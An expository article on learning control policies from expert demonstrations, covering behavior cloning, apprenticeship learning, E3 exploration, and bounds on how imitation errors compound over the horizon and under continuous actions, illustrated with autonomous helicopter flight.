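# Learning policies from a fixed set of expert demonstrations, and whether it is safer than exploration

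## Exploration, demonstrations and what a learner can take from them

Learning from demonstrations trains a machine to do a task using recordings of an expert doing it. The expert is usually a person and sometimes another program. A learning algorithm uses a finite set of recordings, such as several minutes of flying, driving or handling objects, to produce a policy, which is a rule for choosing an action in every situation. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) treats "imitation learning", "learning from demonstration" and "apprenticeship learning" as labels for one field.

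The main alternative to learning from demonstrations is reinforcement learning, in which a machine acts, receives a score and adjusts its behavior to raise the score. Trial and error on real equipment breaks things, which is why people usually consider a fixed set of demonstrations safer. How much safer it is depends on what the demonstrations contain and what the learner still has to try for itself.

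### The vocabulary, on a model helicopter

A group at Stanford University spent much of the 2000s getting radio-controlled helicopters to fly aerobatics without a pilot. Abbeel, Coates and colleagues (2006), in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight*, describe one that is 54 inches long and weighs 13 pounds. Its *state* at any instant is its position, orientation, velocity and angular velocity. An *action* is a setting of four controls. Two tilt the helicopter forward, back or sideways, one turns the nose using the tail rotor, and one changes the lift by changing the pitch of all the main rotor blades together. A computer on the ground sends a new action ten times a second.

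The *dynamics* are the way the next state depends on the present state and the action. Gusts and turbulence make this partly random, so the dynamics take the form of a probability, written $P(s' \mid s, a)$, of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$. A *reward* is a number that scores a state, or a state together with an action. For a helicopter that has to follow a path, it might be a penalty that grows with the square of the distance from the path. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in one attempt, so a ten-second maneuver at ten actions a second has a horizon of 100. The *expected return* of a policy $\pi$ is the total reward it collects over one attempt, averaged over everything that chance might do:

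$$U(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{H} R(s_t) \,\Big|\, \pi\right]$$

A Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a control task, consists of states, actions, dynamics, a horizon, a reward and a distribution over starting states. Abbeel and Ng point out in *Exploration and Apprenticeship Learning in Reinforcement Learning* (2005) that most of these are easy to supply. The machine determines the states and actions, and the task normally determines the horizon and reward. The dynamics are harder, and engineers often have to estimate them from data.

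### Why trial and error needs exploration

If every item is available, the learner can find a good policy by computation alone. If the dynamics are missing, it needs data, and the data it gets depend on how it behaves. A helicopter that only hovers upright yields no information about flying upside down. Kearns and Singh (2002), in *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time*, describe the resulting trade-off: a learner that always takes the action that looks best so far may never find the best behavior, while one that keeps experimenting delays its reward.

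The crudest way to explore is to take a random action occasionally. García and Fernández (2015) observe in *A Comprehensive Survey on Safe Reinforcement Learning* that on a helicopter this may cause repeated crashes. Kearns and Singh's algorithm, E3 (for "Explicit Explore or Exploit"), replaces most of the randomness with planning. It works on systems with a finite number $N$ of states. In an unfamiliar state, the learner takes the action it has tried there least often and records what follows. Once it has tried every action there enough times, the state counts as "known". The learner then builds a partial model from the known states and one artificial state that represents all the others.

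Whenever the learner reaches a known state, it solves two planning problems in this model. The first uses the actual rewards and gives an exploitation policy, which has the highest expected return. The second gives the maximum reward for reaching the artificial state and zero for everything else, so it yields an exploration policy, the one most likely to take the system out of the modeled region within $H$ steps. The learner uses the exploitation policy if its return is close enough to the best possible, and the exploration policy otherwise.

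A short argument shows that one of the two policies must be useful. Suppose the best policy for the whole system would lose more than some amount $\alpha$ of reward if it could earn reward only while it stayed among known states. The missing reward must come from attempts that leave those states, and no attempt can earn more than some maximum $G$. The best policy therefore leaves the known region with probability above $\alpha/G$, and the exploration policy is at least as likely to do so. Each departure adds data about an unknown state, and there are only $N$ states to learn about. Kearns and Singh conclude that the number of actions needed grows only polynomially, as a fixed power of $N$, $H$ and the required precision, whereas earlier results for the general case had given no finite bound.

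Polynomial can still be enormous. In the proof, a state becomes known after a number of trials of *each* action of the order of

$$\left(\frac{N H G}{\varepsilon}\right)^{4} \sigma^2 \log\frac{1}{\delta},$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the shortfall one will tolerate, $\delta$ the tolerated chance of failure and $\sigma^2$ the largest variance of the reward. Cut each of the helicopter's twelve dimensions into ten intervals and $N$ is already a trillion. The words "each action" matter as much as the size of the number. To count a hover one meter above the ground as known, the learner must have tried full downward thrust there, many times.

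Kearns and Singh left very large state spaces for later work. Henaff (2019), in *Explicit Explore-Exploit Algorithms in Continuous State Spaces*, addressed them with a set of dynamics models that all fit the experience so far, and explored by searching for policies whose predicted outcomes differ most across the models. This avoids having to visit every state, but it still steers the agent toward the states about which the data provide the least information.

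### When a mistake cannot be undone

Crashes hardly matter for a simulated helicopter, because anyone can reset a simulation, but they do matter for a real one. Abbeel and Ng objected in 2005 that E3 would have an autonomous helicopter explore parts of the state space that end in a crash, and that exploring unfamiliar states in a chemical plant might well cause an explosion. A year later, Abbeel and colleagues wrote that exploration policies do not even attempt to fly well and would invariably crash the helicopter. These are engineers' predictions, and neither paper reports a trial of E3 on a helicopter. However, Abbeel and Ng do report that their group's first crash happened while an expert human pilot was exploring the limits of the flight envelope by pushing the control sticks through their extreme ranges. The strain broke up the rotor head in mid-air.

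E3's mathematical guarantee does not protect the learner from crashing while it explores. In the version for discounted returns, where later rewards count for less, Kearns and Singh promise a policy that is nearly optimal from the state in which the algorithm halts. If the learner has already crashed beyond recovery, every policy is optimal from that state, so the guarantee holds anyway. Their main proof for long-run average reward assumes that a policy's eventual behavior does not depend on where it starts, which rules out any permanent crash that a better policy could have avoided. They extend the result to systems without this property, but to do so they redefine the best performance that one can expect of a learner.

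García and Fernández point out that a learner relying only on its own experience has to enter a bad state before it can label it as bad, and that it cannot recover from some bad states, whatever it does next. Avoiding those states from the start requires outside knowledge. Newer robots still have practical reasons to limit exploration. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, list the time, equipment, energy and human supervision that real attempts require, and note that a failure can leave a robot in a situation where its original plan no longer applies.

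### Three uses for a teacher

Outside knowledge usually means a teacher, and García and Fernández sort the uses of one into three.

A learner can start from a teacher's examples and then explore as usual. The winning entry in the helicopter task of a 2009 reinforcement learning competition worked this way. Its designers started an evolutionary search from neural networks that copied error-free teachers, and allowed only slight changes to those networks. The weakness of this approach is that further exploration can still reach states for which the examples give no guidance.

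A teacher can also advise the learner while it explores. In some systems the learner asks for help, for example when its current state is too far from any it has visited before. In others the teacher watches and steps in. Constant supervision takes a lot of the teacher's time, and a learner that asks for help only once it is in an unfamiliar state may ask too late.

The remaining use of demonstrations is to derive a policy from a finite set of them, without further help from the teacher. García and Fernández describe this as learning in an "off-line and, hence, safe" manner, so their claim of safety depends heavily on the learning being off-line. They also name two drawbacks. The quality of the demonstrations limits the learner, and it is unclear what the learner should do in a state that no demonstration contains.

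### What a set of demonstrations contains

Each line of a helicopter's flight log records the state $s$, the pilot's action $a$, and the state $s'$ a moment later. The pair $(s, a)$ is an example of *what to do*, and behavior cloning trains a policy by supervised learning to reproduce such pairs. The triple $(s, a, s')$ is a sample of *how the system responds*, and it is just as good a sample if the pilot was flying badly. A learner might also want to know *what the expert is aiming at*, which has to be inferred from the pattern of whole flights. In *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) treat repeated attempts at a maneuver as noisy versions of one intended trajectory, which the pilot never flew perfectly, and estimate that trajectory from all the attempts together.

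A learner cannot directly use information that is missing from the recorded demonstrations. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis distinguish a large group of methods that work from states alone, as when the only record is a video. In these cases the learner also has to infer the actions.

The 2010 helicopter work used very different data to learn maneuvers and to learn rough dynamics. For each maneuver, the group recorded about ten demonstrations and typically kept the best five. For the rough dynamics, they recorded 20 minutes of flight at 100 readings a second, or 120,000 readings. During those 20 minutes, the pilot made sudden step inputs to each control instead of demonstrating a maneuver, because such inputs reveal the helicopter's response with less data. This was effectively exploration, but by someone who already knew how to fly.

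Textbooks often mention only two of the three possibilities. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026), for instance, divides imitation learning into behavior cloning and inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward function that would explain the expert's behavior. Ng and Russell (2000) gave the standard statement of that problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The two-way division omits learning the dynamics, although much of the helicopter work depended on it.

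### Two procedures called apprenticeship learning

The omission is easy to miss because "apprenticeship learning" is a name for the whole field and also for two quite different procedures by the same two people.

*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) covers the case where the learner has access to the dynamics but not the reward. Its motivating example is highway driving, where a driver trades off speed, following distance, distance from pedestrians, lane choice and other factors. Abbeel and Ng admit that they can drive but could not confidently write down the weights on these factors. Their algorithm alternates between inferring weights from demonstrations and planning with them, until it has policies that match the expert on the features that make up the reward.

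The 2005 procedure is given the reward but not the dynamics, the reverse of the 2004 algorithm. The learner fits a dynamics model to the teacher's flights, plans in it, tries the resulting policy on the real helicopter and adds the new data if the policy falls short. Both methods aim to perform close to the expert's level or better, and the 2006 helicopter project drew on both, using the 2005 procedure for the dynamics and a hand-adjusted variant of the 2004 algorithm for the reward. Because the 2004 algorithm is given the dynamics, it can do all its learning inside a model, whereas the 2005 algorithm has to test its policies on the real helicopter.

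### Who has to be available during learning

That difference in what a method needs after the recording stops is separate from the question of what it learns. *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) defines the cases. In *offline* imitation, the learner has a set of independent expert trajectories and no further contact with the system or the expert. In *interactive* imitation, the learner acts on the system and can ask the expert what to do in the states it reaches, though it sees no rewards. DAgger, which repeatedly adds the expert's answers to the training data, is the best-known method of this kind. *Online* learning more broadly covers any method that acts on the system while it learns, with or without an expert to consult, so it includes ordinary reinforcement learning.

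Whether inverse reinforcement learning requires interaction with the system depends on where the dynamics come from. Viano and colleagues allow the learner either to interact with the system or to use known dynamics. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) assumes that the learner interacts with the system online in the last step, when it turns the inferred reward into a policy. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis list one inverse reinforcement learning method from 2016 that trains online and several from 2022 onward that train offline.

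| Method | Assumed known | What it learns | Needs the real system again? | Needs the expert again? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | Neither reward nor dynamics | Policy | No | No |
| Apprenticeship learning (2004) | Dynamics, and the features that make up the reward | Reward weights, then policy | Not if the dynamics are known | No |
| Apprenticeship learning (2005) | Reward | Dynamics, then policy | Yes, to test each policy | No |
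| Offline planning in a learned model | Reward | Dynamics, then policy | No | No |
| Interactive imitation (DAgger) | Neither reward nor dynamics | Policy | Yes | Yes |
| E3 | Neither reward nor dynamics | Both, then policy | Yes, and it explores | Has no expert |

García and Fernández's leading examples of "off-line and, hence, safe" learning are the 2005 algorithm and the 2010 helicopter work that grew out of it. But they also say the last step of that approach is to run the policy on the real system, so the procedure is not entirely offline, even though the model-fitting and planning are.

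## Copying the expert's actions, and how mistakes add up

Behavior cloning needs only the recordings. It trains a policy to predict the expert's action from each recorded state. This is supervised learning, the same technique used to train programs to label photographs.

Suppose there are $n$ demonstrations of $H$ steps each, and a *class* $\Pi$ of candidate policies, such as all those that a neural network of a certain shape can express. Behavior cloning picks the candidate

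$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi \in \Pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{t=1}^{H} \log \frac{1}{\pi(a_t^i \mid s_t^i)},$$

where $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the policy gives to action $a$ in state $s$, and the superscript $i$ numbers the demonstrations. A term is zero if the policy was certain of the action that the expert took. It grows without limit as the policy's probability for that action approaches zero. The usual name for this penalty is the *log loss*. A cruder version of behavior cloning simply counts the recorded actions that the policy gets wrong.

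The formula can leave out the system's dynamics because they are the same for every candidate policy. The probability of a whole demonstration is the product of the starting state's probability, the policy's probability for each action, and the system's probability for each next state. Taking logarithms turns this product into a sum in which only the policy's terms differ between candidates. Cao and Xie (2026), in *Understanding Behavior Cloning with Action Quantization*, use this to show that minimizing the log loss is the same as maximum likelihood estimation, which chooses the policy that makes the complete recorded trajectories most probable.

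In *ALVINN*, Pomerleau (1988) trained a three-layer neural network on simulated road images to turn input from a camera and a laser range finder into a steering direction. The network then steered a test vehicle along real roads at Carnegie Mellon University. In *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, Pomerleau later had the network learn from a person driving the vehicle, a modified Chevy van.

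### From one slip to a ruined attempt

Supervised learning normally assumes that a program will be used on examples from the same source as its training examples. Ross and Bagnell (2010) pointed out in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that a cloned policy breaks this assumption, because its own actions determine which states it encounters next. When a photo-labeling program mistakes a cat for a dog, the error doesn't affect which photo comes next, but a cloned helicopter policy that pushes the stick too far must then control a tilted helicopter.

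Let $e$ be the probability that the policy picks a wrong action, measured on the states that the expert visits. If mistakes had no effect on later states, an attempt of $H$ steps would contain $eH$ mistakes on average. At the opposite extreme, one mistake takes the learner to states that no demonstration contains, and every later step is also wrong.

The first slip comes at step $t$ if the learner gets $t-1$ steps right and the next one wrong, which has probability $e(1-e)^{t-1}$. It then spoils $H-t+1$ steps, counting the slip itself. Adding up over all the steps at which the first slip might come gives the expected number of mistakes:

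$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} (H-t+1)\, e\,(1-e)^{t-1} \;\approx\; \frac{eH^2}{2} \quad \text{when } eH \text{ is small.}$$

With $e = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the length of a ten-second helicopter maneuver, the policy makes an average of 0.1 mistakes per attempt if errors do not spread and about 4.9 if they do. In the second case, about 90% of attempts contain no mistake, and the rest go wrong for half their length on average. If the maneuver lasts twenty seconds, the first average doubles to 0.2, while the second almost quadruples to 18.8. The second average eventually grows more slowly, because an attempt cannot go wrong for more than $H$ steps.

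*A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) restates the 2010 result as a theorem. If each step has a cost between 0 and 1, and a policy has average error rate $e$ on the expert's states, then its total cost over an attempt of $H$ steps exceeds the expert's by at most $eH^2$.

A short argument shows why, at least when the expert always takes the same action in the same state. Suppose the learner watches the expert fly and names the action it would have taken at each step. It disagrees with the expert $eH$ times per attempt on average, so the chance that it disagrees at least once is at most $eH$. If it never disagrees, it would have flown the same flight by itself, and otherwise it loses at most $H$. The expected loss is therefore at most $eH \times H = eH^2$, which is 10 in the example. This is about twice the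 4.9 found above because the bound counts every mistake as if it happened at the first step.

The expert's ability to recover from a mistake does not help the learner if the demonstrations never show it. A good pilot can level a tilted helicopter but seldom lets it tilt that way, so the recordings may contain no example of leveling it.

The quadratic growth can occur. Ross and colleagues give an example from Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item of a sequence from the previous one. In training, the previous item is always correct, but in use it is the program's own last prediction. Kääriäinen's formula for the expected number of mistakes gives 4.7 for the same $e$ and $H$, close to the worst case.

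But the theorem takes the error rate as given. A practitioner can choose only the number of demonstrations, $n$, and the theorem doesn't show how small an error rate $n$ demonstrations will produce. In Ross and Bagnell's own example of quadratic growth, a particular policy errs at rate $e$. A later analysis found that behavior cloning would never produce that policy, because on that system it learns to match the expert perfectly from a single demonstration.

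### How many demonstrations a table needs

*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues, 2020) analyzes what any learner could achieve with $n$ demonstrations in a system with a finite number $N$ of states. The expert's choice may depend on the step number as well as the state, so the learner keeps a table with a separate entry for every state at every step. It copies the expert where a demonstration fills in the entry and guesses everywhere else.

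If the expert always acts the same way in a given state at a given step, the learner can go wrong only at entries that no demonstration has filled. Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step $t$ with probability $p$. All $n$ demonstrations miss that state at that step with probability $(1-p)^n$, so it adds at most $p(1-p)^n$ to the learner's error rate. Common states add little because they are almost always in the data, and very rare ones add little because they hardly ever come up. Whatever $p$ is, the contribution stays below $4/(9n)$. Summed over all the states, this gives an error rate below $4N/(9n)$, and the $eH^2$ theorem turns it into a shortfall of the order of

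$$\frac{N H^2}{n},$$

where the *shortfall* is the expert's expected return minus the learner's.

By Rajaraman and colleagues' constants, a task with 1,000 states, 100 steps and a reward of one point per step would need about 444,000 demonstrations to keep the loss to 10 points out of 100. If errors did not spread, 4,400 would be enough. The Stanford group managed with about five demonstrations per maneuver, even though a table of a helicopter's states would need far more than 1,000 entries.

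Rajaraman and colleagues constructed a kind of system to show that even a cleverer learner can't always avoid the square. In each ordinary state, the expert's action earns a point, and the next state is then drawn at random from a fixed distribution. Any other action leads to a dead state, where the learner earns nothing for the rest of the attempt. The distribution has one common state and $N-2$ rare ones, and each rare state has probability $1/(n+1)$. For any particular step, about 37% of all sets of $n$ demonstrations will lack a given rare state. Seeing that state at step 3 doesn't help at step 70, because the expert may act differently there. The learner therefore has to guess with probability of the order of $N/n$ at each step, and one wrong guess loses all the remaining points. No learner can get its shortfall below the order of $NH^2/n$ on every such system, so behavior cloning is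 as good as any method in the worst case.

Letting the learner query the expert during training, as in DAgger, makes no difference on this system. A learner that departs from the expert's action enters the dead state, where further queries teach it nothing useful.

In an unfamiliar state, a cloning program lacks both the expert's action and information about where its own actions lead. Given the dynamics, it can work out the consequences of its actions and correct some of its mistakes. Rajaraman and colleagues designed an algorithm for this case, MIMIC-MD, which splits the demonstrations into two halves. It copies every action found in the first half. For states missing from that half, it chooses actions so that its attempts, after reaching such a state, would pass through each state and action about as often as the expert's do in the second half.

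For an expert who does not randomize, this reduces the shortfall to the order of $NH^{3/2}/n$, an improvement by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, or ten for a hundred steps. They also prove that no algorithm with this knowledge can do better than $NH/n$. MIMIC-MD is mainly of theoretical interest, because its optimization problem can take impractically long to solve exactly. It still has a guarantee when the solution or the dynamics are approximate. This is one reason to use the $(s, a, s')$ triples in a demonstration, which behavior cloning does not use.

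### When one rule covers every step

A table with separate entries for each step is an odd way to represent a skill, since a driver who has learned to brake for a red light in the third minute of a trip also brakes for one in the seventieth. In *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed that the extra factor of $H$ disappears for policies that apply what they learn at one step to other steps.

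Let $M$ be the number of candidate policies in the class, and let $R$ be the largest total reward that an attempt can earn. With one point per step, $R = H$. If the only reward is a single point for success at the end, $R = 1$. Foster and colleagues assume that the expert does not randomize and that the expert's policy is one of the $M$ candidates. They prove that with probability at least $1-\delta$, behavior cloning with the log loss has

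$$U(\pi_E) - U(\hat{\pi}) \;\le\; \frac{8R \log(2M/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy and $U$ is the expected return. The older reasoning gives $RH \log(M/\delta)/n$, up to a constant, which is worse by a factor of $H$.

The older reasoning has an extra factor of $H$ because it combines two worst cases that don't occur together. It first bounds the error rate per step by about $\log M / n$, then multiplies by $H$ to bound the chance of a mistake somewhere in the attempt. Neither step can be tightened in general, but the first is tight only when mistakes are concentrated in a few attempts where the learner would get nearly everything wrong, and the second is tight only when mistakes are spread out, about one per attempt.

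Foster and colleagues avoid this by working with whole attempts. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner would disagree with the expert *anywhere* in an attempt. The learner's shortfall is at most $R\rho$, since the learner loses nothing on attempts without a disagreement. The remaining step, showing that $\rho$ is small, takes only a few lines if the candidates do not randomize either.

A candidate that disagrees with even one recorded action has given that action probability zero, so its log loss is infinite and training rejects it. A candidate that disagrees with the expert in a fraction $\rho$ of attempts matches all $n$ independent demonstrations with probability $(1-\rho)^n$, which is at most $\exp(-\rho n)$. With $M$ candidates, the probability that any candidate with $\rho$ above $\log(M/\delta)/n$ matches every demonstration is at most $\delta$. At least one candidate always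 matches them all, because the expert's own policy is among the candidates. So, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the policy that training picks disagrees with the expert in at most a fraction $\log(M/\delta)/n$ of attempts. This bound does not depend on the horizon, because each demonstration counts as one example however long it is.

The full proof also covers candidates that give probabilities to several actions, which a single recorded action cannot eliminate. Here Foster and colleagues use the fact that behavior cloning is maximum likelihood estimation over whole trajectories. Standard theory bounds how far the learner's distribution of trajectories, $P$, can be from the expert's, $Q$, in terms of the squared Hellinger distance:

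$$D^2(P, Q) = \sum_{\text{trajectories}} \left(\sqrt{P} - \sqrt{Q}\right)^2 \;\le\; \frac{2\log(M/\delta)}{n}.$$

They then prove that $\rho$ is at most four times this distance. Because $\rho$ measures whether the learner and the expert disagree at all, and the two behave identically until their first disagreement, it is the same whichever of them is flying. This removes the old difficulty that training measures the learner on the expert's states, while its performance depends on its own states.

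### Why the two results agree

Foster and colleagues list seven earlier papers whose intuition goes against their result, and Rajaraman and colleagues had proved that no method can avoid error that grows with the square of the horizon. Both theorems are correct, and the size of the policy class explains why they don't conflict.

The table with $N$ states and $A$ possible actions can be filled in $A^N$ ways if it serves for all steps, so $\log M = N \log A$. If every step has its own table, there are $A^{NH}$ ways and $\log M = HN \log A$, which reintroduces a dependence on the horizon $H$.

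| Policy class | $\log M$ | Shortfall with one point per step ($R = H$) | Shortfall with one point per attempt ($R = 1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One table for all steps | $N \log A$ | of order $H N \log A / n$ | of order $N \log A / n$ |
| A separate table for each step | $H N \log A$ | of order $H^2 N \log A / n$ | of order $H N \log A / n$ |

With a separate table and one point for each step, the formula of Foster and colleagues gives the same $H^2$ growth that Rajaraman and colleagues showed to be unavoidable. In the earlier example of 1,000 states and 100 steps, with two actions and a 5% chance of failure, the formula requires about 56,000 demonstrations if all steps share one table and 5.5 million if each step has its own. The 5.5 million is larger than the 444,000 above because the general formula has looser constants, but both figures grow with the square of the horizon.

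The system with the dead state also shows this. It is hard because the learner may never have seen a given rare state at step 70. If the expert followed the same rule at every step, seeing the state at any step would be enough, and each demonstration would give the learner a hundred chances to see it instead of one. A set of $n$ demonstrations would then almost certainly contain every rare state somewhere, and the learner would rarely end up in the dead state.

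Practical systems nearly always use one rule for all steps, such as a neural network that maps states to actions with the same weights throughout. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) gives this as its example of a class whose log-size does not depend on $H$. Counting candidates makes no sense when a network's weights can take any value, but other measures of size can replace the count. For policies that score actions by a weighted sum of $d$ features, Foster and colleagues find that $d$ replaces $\log M$, up to logarithmic factors.

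The remaining single factor of $H$ cannot be removed. Foster and colleagues describe a system with two states, two actions and two candidate policies, where each step earns up to one point. No learner can guarantee a shortfall below the order of $H/n$ on this system, even if it can consult the expert as it goes. A situation that arises in one attempt out of $n$ will be missing from over a third of all sets of $n$ demonstrations, and a wrong guess there can ruin the whole attempt.

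They also tested the theory on tasks whose length they could vary, including Walker2d, in which a simulated stick figure has to walk to the right, and the Atari game Beamrider. For each task, they trained an expert network by reinforcement learning, recorded its behavior, and trained a new network of the same shape on the recordings. They rescaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every length. Under the theory, the new network's shortfall relative to the expert should then not depend on the task's length. On Walker2d it did not, and on Beamrider it shrank slightly as the game got longer.

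The shortfall did grow with length on a third task, closing a string of open brackets in the right order. Longer strings needed a more complex expert network, judging by the size of its weights, so the class of policies that had to contain the expert also grew with $H$. On a car-racing task, the shortfall and the network's complexity both grew mildly. These results fit the theory well, but the conditions were favorable. The expert and learner were networks of the same shape, which guarantees the theorem's main assumption. There would be no such guarantee if the expert were a human pilot.

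### What the guarantee covers

Behavior cloning guarantees average return only relative to the expert. The guarantee does not require a good expert, and a perfect clone of a mediocre expert will also be mediocre. But because the learner never uses the reward, the guarantee holds for any reward function with the same range, including one that nobody has written down.

A limit on average loss still allows occasional severe failures. A policy that may lose 10 points out of 100 on average could fly each maneuver a little worse than the pilot, or fly nine maneuvers perfectly and crash at the start of the tenth. The compounding argument suggests that losses on an unforgiving system will look more like the second case. More demonstrations make such crashes rarer but no less severe.

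The theorem also depends on several assumptions. The first is *realizability*, which means that the class contains the expert's policy. This is a strong assumption when the expert is human. A pilot reacts to where the helicopter was a fraction of a second ago, so a rule that uses only the helicopter's present state cannot reproduce the pilot's behavior exactly. If the best policy in the class still errs at some rate $e_0$, extra demonstrations will not remove that error. Foster and colleagues note that for the version of cloning that counts wrong actions, a term of order $e_0 H^2$ then reappears when every step carries reward. Viano and colleagues accordingly treat a learner too limited to represent the expert as a case where asking the expert may still help.

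The fast $1/n$ rate also requires an expert who always takes the same action in the same state. If the expert randomizes, the general error bound from Foster and colleagues shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

A learner that agrees with the expert is guaranteed to earn the same reward only if the dynamics are the same in use as they were during the recording. Goel and colleagues point out that even a modest change in the dynamics can make this guarantee vacuous, however much data there is.

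The arguments above count disagreements, which makes sense when there are only a few actions to choose from. But the helicopter's four controls can take any value within a range. A policy that sets each of them slightly differently from the pilot disagrees at every step, so by this count its error rate is 100%, although it may fly perfectly well. Cao and Xie note that neither counting errors nor the log loss is enough for imitating a deterministic expert on a deterministic system with continuous actions. The policy's performance on such a system depends on how far off each action is and whether the system shrinks or magnifies the difference.

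## Why continuous control is harder to imitate

The guarantee from Foster and colleagues relies on the learner choosing exactly the expert's action throughout most attempts. The learner can do this when it picks from a list, such as the buttons of a game controller or the words of a language, but not when it sets a continuous value such as a steering angle.

*The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a small example in which the expert's action depends on a single number between 0 and 1 and never changes faster than that number does. A learner that sees the exact action at $n$ random points can come within about $1/n$ of the expert. But no learner can guarantee any chance of an exact match at a new point, however large $n$ is. More data therefore can't make bounds that count disagreements useful, and a useful theory has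 to start from how the system responds to small errors.

### What stability means

Take two runs of the same system that start in slightly different states or receive slightly different actions. The system is *exponentially stable* if the effect of every such difference dies away by at least a fixed percentage per step. In symbols, there are constants $C \ge 1$ and $\rho < 1$ such that

$$\|s_{t+1} - s'_{t+1}\| \;\le\; C\rho^{t}\,\|s_1 - s'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} C\rho^{t-k}\,\|a_k - a'_k\|.$$

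With $\rho = 0.9$, a run whose actions are all off by 0.01 stays within $0.1\,C$ of the correct run, however long it lasts.

A system is *open-loop* stable if it is stable when left alone, and *closed-loop* stable if it is stable while a policy reacts to its state. A broom balanced on a hand is only closed-loop stable, since it falls unless the hand moves skillfully to keep it up. Simchowitz and colleagues assume both kinds of stability for their main result, so the effects of a mistake fade both when the system is left alone and when the expert controls it.

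Neither assumption covers the learner's policy, whose reactions to the state may magnify an error that the system alone would have damped. A one-millimeter error that grows by 10% at every step reaches about 14 meters after 100 steps and 190 kilometers after 200.

### Two systems that produce the same demonstrations

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that this can happen to any smooth, deterministic imitator of a smooth, deterministic expert. Their proof centers on a pair of systems, shown here with rounded numbers. The state has two components, $p$ and $q$, and the action has two, $u$ and $v$. A prime marks the value at the next step.

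| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Next $p$ | $p' = 1.27p + 0.4q + u$ | $p' = -0.93p + 0.4q + u$ |
| Next $q$ | $q' = -0.4p + 0.46q + v$ | $q' = 0.46q + v$ |
| Expert's $u$ | $-1.27p - 0.4q$ | $0.93p - 0.4q$ |
| Expert's $v$ | $0.4p$ | $0$ |

Both systems are stable without control. System A is stable despite the factor of 1.27 because a positive $p$ pushes $q$ down, and a lower $q$ then pulls $p$ back. Each expert brings $p$ to zero in a single step on its own system, but the same policy would more than double the size of $p$ at every step on the other system.

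Now suppose every demonstration starts with $p = 0$. Both experts then choose $u = -0.4q$ and $v = 0$, and both systems move from $(0, q)$ to $(0, 0.46q)$. The recordings are identical, so the learner cannot tell which system it is on, however many demonstrations it has.

A learner that copies the expert will choose $u = -0.4q$ when $p$ is zero, but it has to choose its own response when $p$ is not zero. Any smooth response is approximately linear near zero, so $u \approx ap - 0.4q$ for some number $a$. Each step then multiplies $p$ by $1.27 + a$ on system A and by $-0.93 + a$ on system B. For $p$ to shrink, $a$ must lie between $-2.27$ and $-0.27$ on system A, and between $-0.07$ and $1.93$ on system B. No value of $a$ makes $p$ shrink on both systems. The best compromise, $a = -0.17$, makes the size of $p$ grow by a factor of 1.1 per step on either system.

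A policy that does nothing would be safe on both systems, but it would be a poor copy of the expert. Once the learner copies the expert's $-0.4q$ term, it cancels the link from $q$ to $p$ that was keeping system A stable.

The full construction also needs a way to make $p$ nonzero, so half of the attempts start in another region, where the expert's action follows a curve unknown to the learner. The learner gets this curve slightly wrong, which leaves a small nonzero $p$. The expert never makes that mistake, so the demonstrations never show how to correct it.

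Let $\varepsilon_n$ be the error that a good learner can reach on the expert's own data after $n$ demonstrations. The *execution error* is the extra cost that the learner incurs, compared with the expert, when it acts on the system itself. The theorem states that for any algorithm that returns smooth, simple policies, some system in the family gives an average execution error of at least

$$c \cdot \min\left\{1.05^H \varepsilon_n,\; \frac{1}{ML^2}\right\},$$

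where $c$ is a constant, and $L$ and $M$ limit how steep and how curved the policy may be. The factor of 1.05 is only what the proof needs, but over 100 steps it still comes to about 130. If $\varepsilon_n$ falls as $1/n$, then every 14 steps added to the task double the number of demonstrations needed to hold this bound down. Nor does the average come from a few freak attempts, because a companion theorem shows that errors of this size occur with a probability that does not shrink as $n$ or $H$ grows.

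### Which methods the result covers

The theorem restricts the learned policy but not how the algorithm uses the demonstrations, so it applies to behavior cloning, inverse reinforcement learning without further interaction, and offline reinforcement learning, even if the learner knows the cost function. Fitting a dynamics model to the demonstrations does not help, because both systems are consistent with them. Knowing the true dynamics would help, because the learner could then consider only policies that stabilize the real system.

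"Simple" policies include those that add the same random noise in every state. The term excludes policies that remember earlier states, randomize differently in different states, or map states to actions through a very sharply curved function. On stable systems, these excluded policies may avoid some of this difficulty.

If the system may be unstable when left alone, as a hovering helicopter is, changing the policy no longer helps. For such systems, Simchowitz and colleagues prove a lower bound that grows as $2^H \varepsilon_n$ until it reaches a constant. It holds for every offline algorithm and every kind of policy, including those with memory. This is a worst case over systems with many dimensions. For a task of 100 steps, the theorem requires a state of at least 43 numbers. Some tricks do work on a one-dimensional unstable system.

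*Online Imitation Learning for Stabilizing Vlasov–Poisson Plasmas* (2026) gives a physical example, in which the error of a cloned plasma controller grows exponentially. The error grows only polynomially if training reduces the error on states the learner itself reaches, as DAgger does, but such training is no longer offline.

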